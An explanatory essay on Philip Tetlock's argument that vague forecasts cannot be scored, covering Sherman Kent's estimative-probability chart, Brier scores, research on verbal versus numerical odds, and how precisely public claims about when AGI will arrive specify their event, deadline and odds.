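# Vague verbiage: Philip Tetlock's case against forecasts that cannot be scored, and its use on claims about AI

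## What makes a forecast impossible to score?

Vague verbiage is Philip Tetlock's name for wording that defines a forecast's odds, date or event so loosely that no outcome could count against the forecast. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s to check them against events. Much of what commentators publish about the future can't be checked this way. A columnist who writes that a reform "could" bring down a government tells readers very little about how likely that is, and nothing about when. Tetlock had politics and economics in mind, but the same wording is common in public claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work), from people who expect it soon and people who don't.

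Tetlock sets out the argument in two books, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and *Superforecasting* (2015), the second written with the journalist Dan Gardner. The first reports a study that ran from 1984 to 2004. According to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave his experts three possible outcomes for each question, instead of letting them answer in their usual manner, and had them divide ten points among the outcomes according to likelihood. For example, the outcomes for GDP growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. On many questions the average expert did little better than guessing. *Superforecasting* adds a detail that popular retellings leave out, which is that experts beat chance most easily on questions one year ahead and their accuracy fell to about chance at three to five years.

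The second book describes forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid university teams to enter between 2011 and 2015. Many people put probabilities on the same well-defined questions, nearly 500 in all, and received scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. The best 2% or so, whom he named superforecasters, kept up their accuracy from one year to the next.

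### Event, deadline and odds

To score a forecast, a judge has to know what event the forecaster meant, by what date, and how likely the forecaster thought it was. If any of these is missing, the judge has to guess it.

To check whether a forecast defines its event clearly enough to score, Tetlock uses what he calls the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question yes or no without asking what it means. When Tetlock (2015) explained the test in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the example was about AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained that people kept asking him in what year computers would reach human-level intelligence, and got angry when he refused to answer because the question was ill-formed. Tetlock agreed that the question fails the test.

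A missing deadline is easier to overlook. In a passage of *Superforecasting* that Econlib reprints, Tetlock calls a forecast without a time frame absurd, but says it doesn't sound absurd when it is made because the speaker and audience share a rough sense of the period. Years later that sense has faded, and each side can choose the date that suits it. Tetlock does not think the forecasters are usually being dishonest.

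Commentators most often leave out the odds. "Greece could leave the eurozone by the end of 2017" has an event and a date, yet Tetlock and Gardner point out that the speaker might mean a probability of 1% or of 99%. The speaker can claim to have given a warning if Greece leaves, and to have said only that it "could" leave if it stays. The word logically permits anything from 1% to 99%, but Tetlock told the Edge group that people take it to mean about 10% to about 85%, a range still wide enough to fit almost any track record.

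When forecasts cannot be scored, the audience never learns which forecasters to trust. Tetlock likes to compare Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist, with Bill Flack, a retired Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska who answered roughly 300 tournament questions and became a superforecaster. Flack has a dated, scored record. Friedman warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could provoke a nationalist backlash in Russia. Admirers count that as a hit, but nobody can say how much credit he deserves for saying it "could" happen. Tetlock concludes that nobody knows whether Friedman forecasts well or badly, though he rates him highly as a source of questions. He contrasts this with weather forecasting, where meteorologists repeatedly forecast, measure their accuracy and revise. Forecasters who cannot measure their accuracy have no basis for revising.

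Precise forecasts leave room for argument too. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), lists the replies that supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq gave when no weapons of mass destruction turned up. They said that searchers would still find the weapons, that Saddam's allies had moved them to Syria, or that overestimating the danger had been the prudent mistake. A harder case came up in the Edge class. In 1992, one expert predicted that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, with Crimea and some eastern provinces at stake. The forecast earned a terrible score, but in 2014 Russia did more or less what the expert had described. Tetlock said he couldn't ignore this complication, and he was right to be bothered by it. Still, the episode makes a fair case for deadlines. A prediction of war "sooner or later" would now look like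 foresight, but because the expert gave a date, anyone can see that the forecast got the shape of the conflict right and the timing wrong by seventeen years.

### Why vagueness lasts

Tetlock says that prominent pundits have mastered "the art of appearing to go out on a limb" without taking the risk. They describe a vivid scenario, such as a coup or a collapse, and say it "might" happen. The audience remembers the scenario, but if it doesn't happen, the pundit can point to the "might". Tetlock grants that this is rational in a world full of surprises, for pundits whose living depends on keeping the confidence of like-minded readers.

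A famous columnist has little to gain and much to lose by entering a forecasting tournament, because everyone expects him to beat the amateurs. When Gardner invited well-known pundits to take part, more than 90% declined. Some replied that they don't really make predictions. Others said they lacked time, which may well have been true, although Tetlock says that about 50 questions over a year would have been enough to give them reasonable feedback. The refusals are consistent with Tetlock's account of the pundits' motive but don't prove it.

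Buyers of forecasts share the blame. Tetlock and Gardner note that governments, companies and the public seldom ask for evidence of accuracy, and that television producers prefer a guest with one bold story to a guest who weighs several. In an interview quoted by Priceonomics, Tetlock recalls that some critics called him politically naive. In their view, pundits are there to entertain an audience and flatter its prejudices, and accuracy is a side constraint. That may describe the trade correctly, but it does not help an investor or official who takes the entertainment for a forecast and acts on it.

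Forecasters can misremember their own forecasts. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts for the probability that Communist one-party rule in the Soviet Union would end within five years. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991. In 1992 and 1993 he reminded the experts of the question and asked them to recall their answers. On average they recalled a figure 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given, according to the passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

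Tetlock could correct these people because he had written down the numbers they gave him. This is why he calls tournaments a partial antidote to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one saw the result coming. If a pundit only said "could" in 1988, there is no number to check their memory against.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Tetlock takes his main illustration and a good part of his diagnosis from Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates. In 1951 Washington feared that the Soviet Union or its satellites would attack Yugoslavia, whose Communist government had broken with Moscow. The Board concluded that March that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility", as Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. The estimate was clear enough about the event and the deadline, but it gave no odds.

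A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had read the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and got answers from 20% to 80%. He found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the Board had been agreeing for five months on sentences that each member understood differently.

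The phrase still stayed in use. In the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (4 May 1951), the intelligence agencies reviewed new evidence: heavy Soviet equipment arriving in Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania, a Bulgarian tank division and four infantry divisions along the border, and jet aircraft in most of the satellite states. They concluded that these developments gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility". A reader could not tell whether that meant the probability had risen from 20% to 30% or from 65% to 80%.

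Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but realized that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers instead and kept five levels of probability between certainty and impossibility. Kent called the phrases "words of estimative probability."

| Phrase | Odds | Range |
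|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

On this chart, Kent's own estimate of 65% counts as "probable" and his most optimistic colleague's 20% is at the very bottom of "probably not", so one phrase had covered three of the five steps.

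Some colleagues liked Kent's chart, and a few pinned it to their walls, but others laughed. Kent took most seriously the opponents he called "poets", a mild insult. One of them told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets also defended expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for the flavour they add where the evidence would not support "probably". Kent replied that the flavour is that of odds, and that the writer is fudging. He conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that they will miss the meaning of an analyst who has chosen each word from a chart. He wrote that he saw the truth in this but deplored it.

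Foster left early, and Kent retreated. He gave up the idea of an agreed vocabulary, and of printing the chart in the back of every estimate, and spent the following years nagging colleagues one at a time, with some success. Tetlock and Gardner, in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), blame institutional inertia and bad incentives for the chart's failure. (US intelligence agencies now work with a seven-step scale of the same general kind.)

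Kent's essay supports Tetlock's account of the incentives. Kent wrote that analysts faced with a difficult estimate look for an expression that seems to carry a definite meaning but absolves them of responsibility, and he gave "serious possibility" as one example. Half a century later, Tetlock described the same habit as a survival skill. Kent was writing about officials who produced secret papers and had no television audience to please, so the motive evidently does not depend on fame.

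### What the Yugoslavia estimate would have scored

No invasion came. How good was the estimate, then? The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines a version that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score but leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.

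If "serious possibility" meant 20%, the Board scores 0.2² = 0.04, which is very good. At Kent's 65% it scores 0.42, and at 80% it scores 0.64. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so the same sentence did either far better or far worse than that, depending on which Board member's reading is used. An invasion would have reversed the order, giving 0.64 for the 20% reading, 0.12 for Kent's and 0.04 for the 80% reading. After either outcome, some member of the Board could have claimed in good faith that the estimate had done well.

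Kent's judgment may still have been sound, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen 35% of the time. Tetlock and Gardner give a later example of a forecast wrongly judged by a single outcome. A prediction market put the chance that the Supreme Court would strike down Barack Obama's health care law at 75%, which left a 25% chance that the court would uphold it. When the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong.

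A little algebra shows what the score does over many forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* should expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which vanishes only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by shading their real opinions. The second term is the uncertainty in the world, which no forecaster can reduce. Suppose the true chance of an attack in 1951 was 65%. Kent's answer then had an expected score of 0.23 and his most optimistic colleague's had 0.43, even though the colleague's actual score was better.

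One outcome does carry some information. The probability of a year without an invasion was 0.80 if the chance of invasion was 20%, and 0.35 if it was 65%. That outcome was therefore about 2.3 times as likely under the colleague's estimate, which favours the colleague but is far from conclusive. Learning more requires many forecasts. If events to which an analyst gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, the analyst has good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies. But an analyst who writes "serious possibility" fifty times has given no probability to compare with the frequency. The Brier score also rewards boldness when it is justified. A forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and moves towards 1 and 0 accordingly, scores better than one who is well calibrated but always says 50%.

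Scores also show how much more accurate a forecast can seem when the forecaster misremembers it. The expert who gave a probability of 20% in a forecast about the Soviet Communist Party, but later recalled giving 70%, scored 0.64. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09, and lower scores are better.

### Where Kent would give no odds

Kent and Tetlock disagree about the word "possible". Kent's first rule was that writers must never modify it, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". He wanted to reserve the bare word, along with "could", "may" and "might", for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible and on which the evidence supports no odds. If writers used it sparingly, readers would know to make contingency plans when they saw it. Tetlock objects to these words and advises forecasters to give a number even in these cases, starting with a crude one and refining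 it as the scores come in.

Kent had reasons for caution. He describes officials who demanded figures for Chinese missiles years ahead and threatened to go to less competent people if the analysts refused. When the analysts gave in, they relabelled the product as planning assumptions. Another time, they printed a red warning across the tables in case someone separated the numbers from the text. A number invented under pressure looks just like one based on evidence. Tetlock's method can eventually expose worthless guesses by scoring them over enough questions, but it cannot score a bare "possible".

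In principle, Tetlock and Kent are closer than they look. Tetlock told the Edge group that he could do little better than put the chance of intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which is equivalent to Kent's "possible." They differ over how many questions are too uncertain for a more useful estimate. Kent's main candidates were the intentions of secretive governments, including decisions they might not have taken yet. The tournaments give good evidence against him on such questions, which included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory within three months. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of cases, though that figure includes easy questions as well as hard ones. Most of those forecasts covered less than a year. Kent's caution is easier to defend at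 three to five years, where the experts in Tetlock's earlier research did about as well as chance.

Tetlock's second example of misleading wording is the Bay of Pigs invasion. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the general who drafted the report, later said that he and his colleagues had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good". President Kennedy apparently found it more encouraging than that, and the invasion failed. *Superforecasting* puts the odds behind the phrase at 3 to 1 against, or 25%, while Mellers and colleagues, including Tetlock, give roughly 30%. Either figure makes failure much more likely than success.

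Gray believed that his wording contributed to the blunder. It can't have been the only cause, because the chiefs also warned in the same memorandum that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and that the logistics were marginal at best. The rest of the "fair chance" sentence is harder to score than the famous phrase. The chiefs added that even if the plan did not bring the full results at once, it "could contribute to the eventual overthrow of the Castro regime". That clause gives no odds or deadline, so no defeat on the beach could have contradicted it.

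Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, has since asked people in its workshops what probability "fair chance" means. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, at least twice what Gray had in mind.

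## How much is lost when odds are put into words, and can vague forecasts still be scored?

Some expressions of probability cause much less confusion than "fair chance". The journal that printed Kent's essay in 1964 also printed a survey, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials assigned chances out of 100 to 41 common phrases. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% refused to give a number. Only 16 phrases met this standard. Nearly all the analysts put "almost certainly" at about 90%, and nine in ten put "probably" close to 75%. "Could", "might" and "possibly" did not meet the standard, and neither did "serious possibility", thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate. The analysts' most common answer for "serious possibility"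 was 60%, near Kent's 65%, but only half of them came within ten points of 60%, and most answers ranged from 25% to 95%.

The survey probably understates the problem. When a respondent marked several figures, Wark recorded their mean, so someone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%. "May" narrowly reached a consensus at 50%, perhaps because people agreed that it conveys almost no information. On the other hand, only one of the 303 respondents thought that no number suited any of the phrases, although Wark suspected that people who disliked the exercise had not replied.

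When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin later surveyed about 1,700 people, most placed "real possibility" somewhere between roughly 20% and 80%, the same range Kent got from his colleagues. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) reported that 19 language models interpreted "possible" less consistently than any of the ten other expressions tested. The models' average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% in earlier studies of people.

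Readers broadly agree on what "probably" and similar words mean, but they disagree about "possible" and "could", which are the kind of words Tetlock finds in most punditry.

### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker, Tetlock and two colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a forecaster gives up by using a word instead of a number, which surveys of readers can't show. The study took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, and rounded each one to the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into. With two categories, for example, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. With three, every forecast above 67% becomes 83%. The study then compared the Brier scores on each question before and after rounding.

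The categories imitate the ways US intelligence agencies express uncertainty. "We judge" or "we assess" means only that a statement is more likely true than false, which makes two categories. "Low", "moderate" and "high confidence" make three, though strictly speaking confidence describes the basis for an estimate, not the odds. The official scale has seven steps. Tetlock told the Edge group that the agencies had moved from five steps to seven and only later added numbers. In the version the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, "almost certain" covers 95–99%, "very likely" 80–95%, "likely" 55–80% and "roughly even chance" 45–55%, and the three steps below that mirror the three above.

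The table shows how much the Brier scores worsened on average, with the figure for the median question in brackets.

| Vocabulary | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 562% (142%) |
| Three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
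| Official seven steps | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The superforecasters' losses look absurdly large because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives 97% to an event that happens, the score is 0.0009. Rounded to 75%, the same forecast scores 0.0625, about 70 times worse. A few questions like this pull the average far above the median, so the median is a better guide to the typical question.

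For ordinary forecasters, a fixed vocabulary recovers nearly all of the loss. Their average score was 0.153, so a 0.7% loss is about 0.001, too small for most people to notice. This narrows Tetlock's complaint considerably, because a forecaster who writes "likely" to mean 55–80%, in a publication whose readers know that, loses very little by avoiding numbers. Most of the damage comes from having too few categories. The best forecasters, whom readers most want to hear from, are the exception. The seven-step scale with equal steps puts everything from 86% to 100% into one category, while the official seven-step scale keeps 95% and above separate. Using the official scale cuts superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%, so a large part of what they know is evidently how to tell the very likely from the almost certain.

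Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average was about six per question, but on 42% of questions even seven were too few. The average superforecaster could make use of about eleven. Forecasters who had more practice, worked in teams or had an hour's training in probability tended to make finer useful distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy. Part of the effect of practice is statistical, since small losses are easier to detect in people who answer more questions. Still, the result for numerical skill weakens the case of analysts who decline to give odds because they are not mathematicians.

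These losses are a minimum, because the rounding assumes that every reader understands each word exactly as the writer intended. Misreading can make them far larger. Suppose the 25% behind "fair chance" in the Bay of Pigs report was the true probability. A reader who took the phrase to mean 60%, the median in Good Judgment's workshops, should expect a Brier score 0.12 worse than the writer's (the squared gap between 0.60 and 0.25). That is over a hundred times the loss from rounding to the official scale.

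Readers and writers may ignore a printed scale. In an online survey by David Budescu and colleagues, people who could click through to a table of definitions did so only about one time in eight. When US agencies reported on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, they included a guide to fourteen estimative terms but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, used none of them in the key judgments. They wrote "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead, which reduced the number of categories from seven to three.

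The study has other limits. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to use words or numbers. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The finding held for both the shorter and the longer horizons, but none were close to the five or ten years common in claims about AI.

### Do numbers feign rigour?

Kent's poets complained of bogus precision, and their complaint later became official policy. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. When Friedman, Baker and colleagues replaced all the superforecasters' estimates between 57% and 71% with a single value, the scores worsened by 7%, so these forecasters could distinguish between odds within that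 range. For forecasters as a whole, the loss was about 2%, which is more consistent with Lowenthal's doubt.

Even if the numbers are informative, readers might trust them too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and about 3,000 online respondents. In the first experiment, respondents read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local security forces. In the hostage scenario, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and others that there was a 65% chance they were there. If numbers make a forecast seem more rigorous than it is, people who see them should be readier to act and less interested in gathering more information.

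The results went the other way. Online respondents who saw numbers supported the plans less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Among 199 officials who judged only the rescue, average support fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Among the other 208 officials, who judged all three plans, support fell by only 0.1, which could easily be chance.

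Nothing here suggests that numbers make decision makers reckless, but the evidence that numbers make them careful is less clear, because the verbal and numerical versions may not have conveyed the same odds. The researchers turned "unlikely" into 35% when they described the risk of harming civilians, and "very likely" into 80%. Wark's respondents mostly took "unlikely" to mean about 20%, and people typically read "very likely" as about 85%. The numerical version of the rescue therefore probably described a worse plan than most readers of the verbal version had in mind. If so, the experiment is further evidence that writers and readers attach different odds to the same words, and weaker evidence about the effect of using numbers.

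The second experiment went better for the sceptics. Respondents used either percentages or the seven verbal steps to give their own probabilities on 35 questions, mostly about checkable facts such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used words, and among online respondents the gap was 11%. People who used numbers also gave more extreme answers. Officials' answers were on average 26 points from 50% when they used numbers, compared with 19 points when they used words, and the extra certainty wasn't justified.

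To score the verbal answers, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had to assign meanings to the words, and the size of the gap depends on the meanings they chose. When they used the meanings people usually give these words, the officials' gap shrank to 6%. The weakest respondents also accounted for most of the harm from using words. Among respondents who scored better than the median, verbal and numerical answers did about equally well.

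Practice and feedback most likely explain why numbers helped in the tournament and hurt in the experiment, although no experiment here isolates them. The tournament forecasters had volunteered to give probabilities, had made at least 25 predictions in a year, and saw their scores, while the officials were answering a survey. Even in the tournament, ordinary forecasters gained slightly on the median question when the researchers rounded off their most extreme answers. The objection therefore has some force against the first percentages given by someone who has never kept score, and much less against an experienced forecaster's. It is also an objection only to bad numbers, and the researchers could detect the officials' overconfidence because the officials had given answers that could be scored.

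### Scoring forecasts that gave no number

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) set out to score vague forecasts as published. They extracted 237 predicted events, in their original wording, from 14 documents: nine forecasts from Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis; three from the defence publisher Jane's; and the declassified judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates.

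Experienced readers, three for most documents and six for the two intelligence estimates, then wrote down an inferred probability for each event. This was the probability they thought the document implied, regardless of their own views. Where the document gave no deadline, the researchers supplied one. Separate raters, who had not seen the documents, researched whether each event had happened. The researchers averaged the readers' numbers and scored the averages like any other forecast.

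According to one estimate, Turkey was determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers put the chance that it would do so by mid-2009 at 30%, 50% and 70%. One rater decided that it had happened and another that it hadn't, so the forecast was dropped. Overall, though, readers' numbers correlated fairly well, and when two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Of the 237 events, 187 received a usable outcome.

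The documents were fairly well calibrated. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 (80%) happened. Across all levels, the average gap between the inferred probability and the actual frequency was 11 percentage points, slightly better than the 15 or so that Lehner and colleagues estimate for the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study. The documents did poorly by other measures. For example, events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52%. The researchers attribute this to the choice of subjects, since analysts write about hard questions and prefer to describe what they expect to happen. This explanation seems plausible, but it also means that error scores from such documents are not comparable with tournament scores.

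Lehner and colleagues also point out that Tetlock's 2005 study scored experts' answers to questions he had written for them, and did not examine their published forecasts. The study is good evidence about what experts know, but it can't show how accurate their articles were, or even how often those articles were too vague to score.

Many vague forecasts can therefore be scored, provided there are enough of them and someone will pay for the readers and raters. But the method works poorly on the cases that bother Tetlock most. A fifth of the events had no usable outcome and were left out of the results, so an author who is vague enough about the event still avoids being scored. The score also depends partly on the readers, because knowledgeable people who have to interpret "fair chance" may rely on their own sense of what is plausible and so improve a poor forecast. Hindsight does not seem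 to be the main problem, because calibration was about as good for three documents whose readers gave their numbers before the events.

### The Alpha Pundit Challenge

In 2015 Tetlock proposed a similar idea for famous commentators, an "Alpha Pundit Challenge", in a short paper, *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*. Politically balanced panels would read a pundit's article and infer the odds. The organizers would publish the panel's number and invite the pundit to correct it, and superforecasters would answer the same question. The invitation would either get a scorable forecast from the pundit or leave the pundit little reason to complain about the panel's number.

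His worked example was Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who had written in the *Washington Post* that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel's readings ranged from 70% to 99%, with a midpoint of 85%. The superforecasters said 72%. Brier scores show who would have won:

| Forecast | Score if inflation is below target | Score if it is not |
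|---|---|---|
| Summers, read as 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Summers, read as 85% | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Summers, read as 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| Superforecasters, 72% | 0.078 | 0.518 |

If inflation stays below target, Summers wins at 85% or 99% but narrowly loses at 70%. If it doesn't, the winner is reversed at each reading. The winner changes at 72%, near the bottom of the panel's range, so most readings produce the same winner and differ only in the margin. The method would do much worse with "distinct possibility", which Tetlock says can mean anything from 20% to 80%. If the superforecasters said 50%, the choice of reading would decide the match.

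A single match would prove little, and Tetlock acknowledged that the comparison would need many judgments. The panel also fixed only one of the defects in Summers's sentence. The sentence names no country and no date, and somebody has to choose both before anyone can score it.

In March 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for Tetlock's work, expecting the challenge to be one of two main projects. It put a 50% chance on the challenge, "or something like it", converting at least five more pundit predictions into numbers by the end of 2016, according to its account of the grant, *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*. The account doesn't give the outcome, and it is unclear whether anyone ever published a scored comparison of pundits and superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25 whether it came true or not, but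 someone would first have to decide what counts as "something like it".

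## How can a claim that AGI is coming be made scorable?

Larry Summers's sentence about inflation could be checked against official statistics once someone had supplied a country and a date. No statistical office publishes a figure for AGI, so anyone who wants to score a claim that AGI is coming has to decide what would count as AGI, as well as get a deadline and a probability from the speaker.

### What some well-known claims leave out

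Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can use a computer like a remote worker, carry out tasks that take weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though there were also ways it "could take much longer".

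Less than a month of 2026 is left, and nothing that happens in that time can contradict Amodei. He named 2026 but allowed for a delay, so his claim is consistent with powerful AI appearing by New Year's Eve, in 2027 or in 2040. By writing "when (or if)", he also covered the case in which it never appears. He was, however, setting the question of timing aside so that he could discuss what would follow.

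His company went further the next year. In a web summary of its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay. In the advice itself, submitted on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) made the weaker claim that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also the firmer claim that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei returned to words of estimative probability, with "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few.

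Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was vaguer about the date. In September 2024 he wrote that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Altman added that it might take longer. A few thousand days from then could mean March 2030 (2,000 days), December 2032 (3,000) or June 2038 (5,000).

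Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a narrower range in October 2026, when he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI might be two to three years away (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028*, 2026). That puts the end of the range in October 2029, but he gave no odds. Kanchwala (2026) explains in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

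His co-founder Shane Legg does give odds for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028* describes an interview in which he put the chance at 50%. "By 2028" can mean by the start or the end of that year. Digg reported that in November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI *before* 2028, which puts the deadline at the end of 2027.

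Sceptics' claims are no more precise. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, wrote in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer", a remark collected in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. AGI in 2030 would clearly refute Ng, which makes his claim riskier than Amodei's "could". But the standard is so high that a sceptic could reject almost any system by finding one intellectual task it fails. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not represent the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade". If the best system of 2036 is a language model with a new kind of memory, Sutton could call it a different technology and a defender of language models could call it the same one.

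| Claim | Event | Deadline | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI, described but with no test | None | "Could" |
| Anthropic's summary, 2025 | Powerful AI, described but with no test | Early 2027 | "Expect" |
| Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence, no test | None | "Possible" |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition | October 2029 | None |
| Legg, 2026 | Minimal AGI, with a test in outline | End of 2027 | 65% |
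| Ng, 2025 | Any intellectual task a human can do | Not for "decades" | None |

### Why the event is harder to fix than the odds

One question is enough to learn what odds a forecaster had in mind, as when the State Department's planning chief asked Sherman Kent what "serious possibility" meant. If Amodei said that "could" had meant 40%, that would fill the gap in the last column. But people who agree on a probability for AGI may still have different events in mind, and nobody can tell that from the probability alone.

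Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* shows how widely definitions of AGI vary. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is whether a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Amodei's powerful AI could outperform every Nobel laureate and still fail both tests, because it has no body with which to grease a car or make coffee.

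The definition can also change during an argument. Legg wrote on social media that AGI was not too far off, and defined it as AI that outperforms the ordinary person at nearly every mental task people can usually do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied "I seriously doubt it" in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*. He credited Legg with clarity but complained that this definition "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the one they had discussed in public a year earlier. The two could therefore agree that a system met Legg's definition and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

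Ng makes a similar complaint about companies in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. He calls AGI "a term of hype rather than a term with a precise meaning" and objects that businesses justify promising it within a few quarters by setting a much lower bar. He proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which the machine has to do work tasks as well as a person one might hire. Without fixed criteria, a company can lower the bar after the event and a committed sceptic can raise it, and both have an incentive to do so.

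The arrival of AGI is also harder to date than an invasion or an election, because AI systems improve unevenly. They can be far better than people at one kind of work while failing at another that people find easy. Taylor assessed Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, judged it "mostly false", and noted that this unevenness makes such claims hard to evaluate.

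### Resolution criteria for AGI

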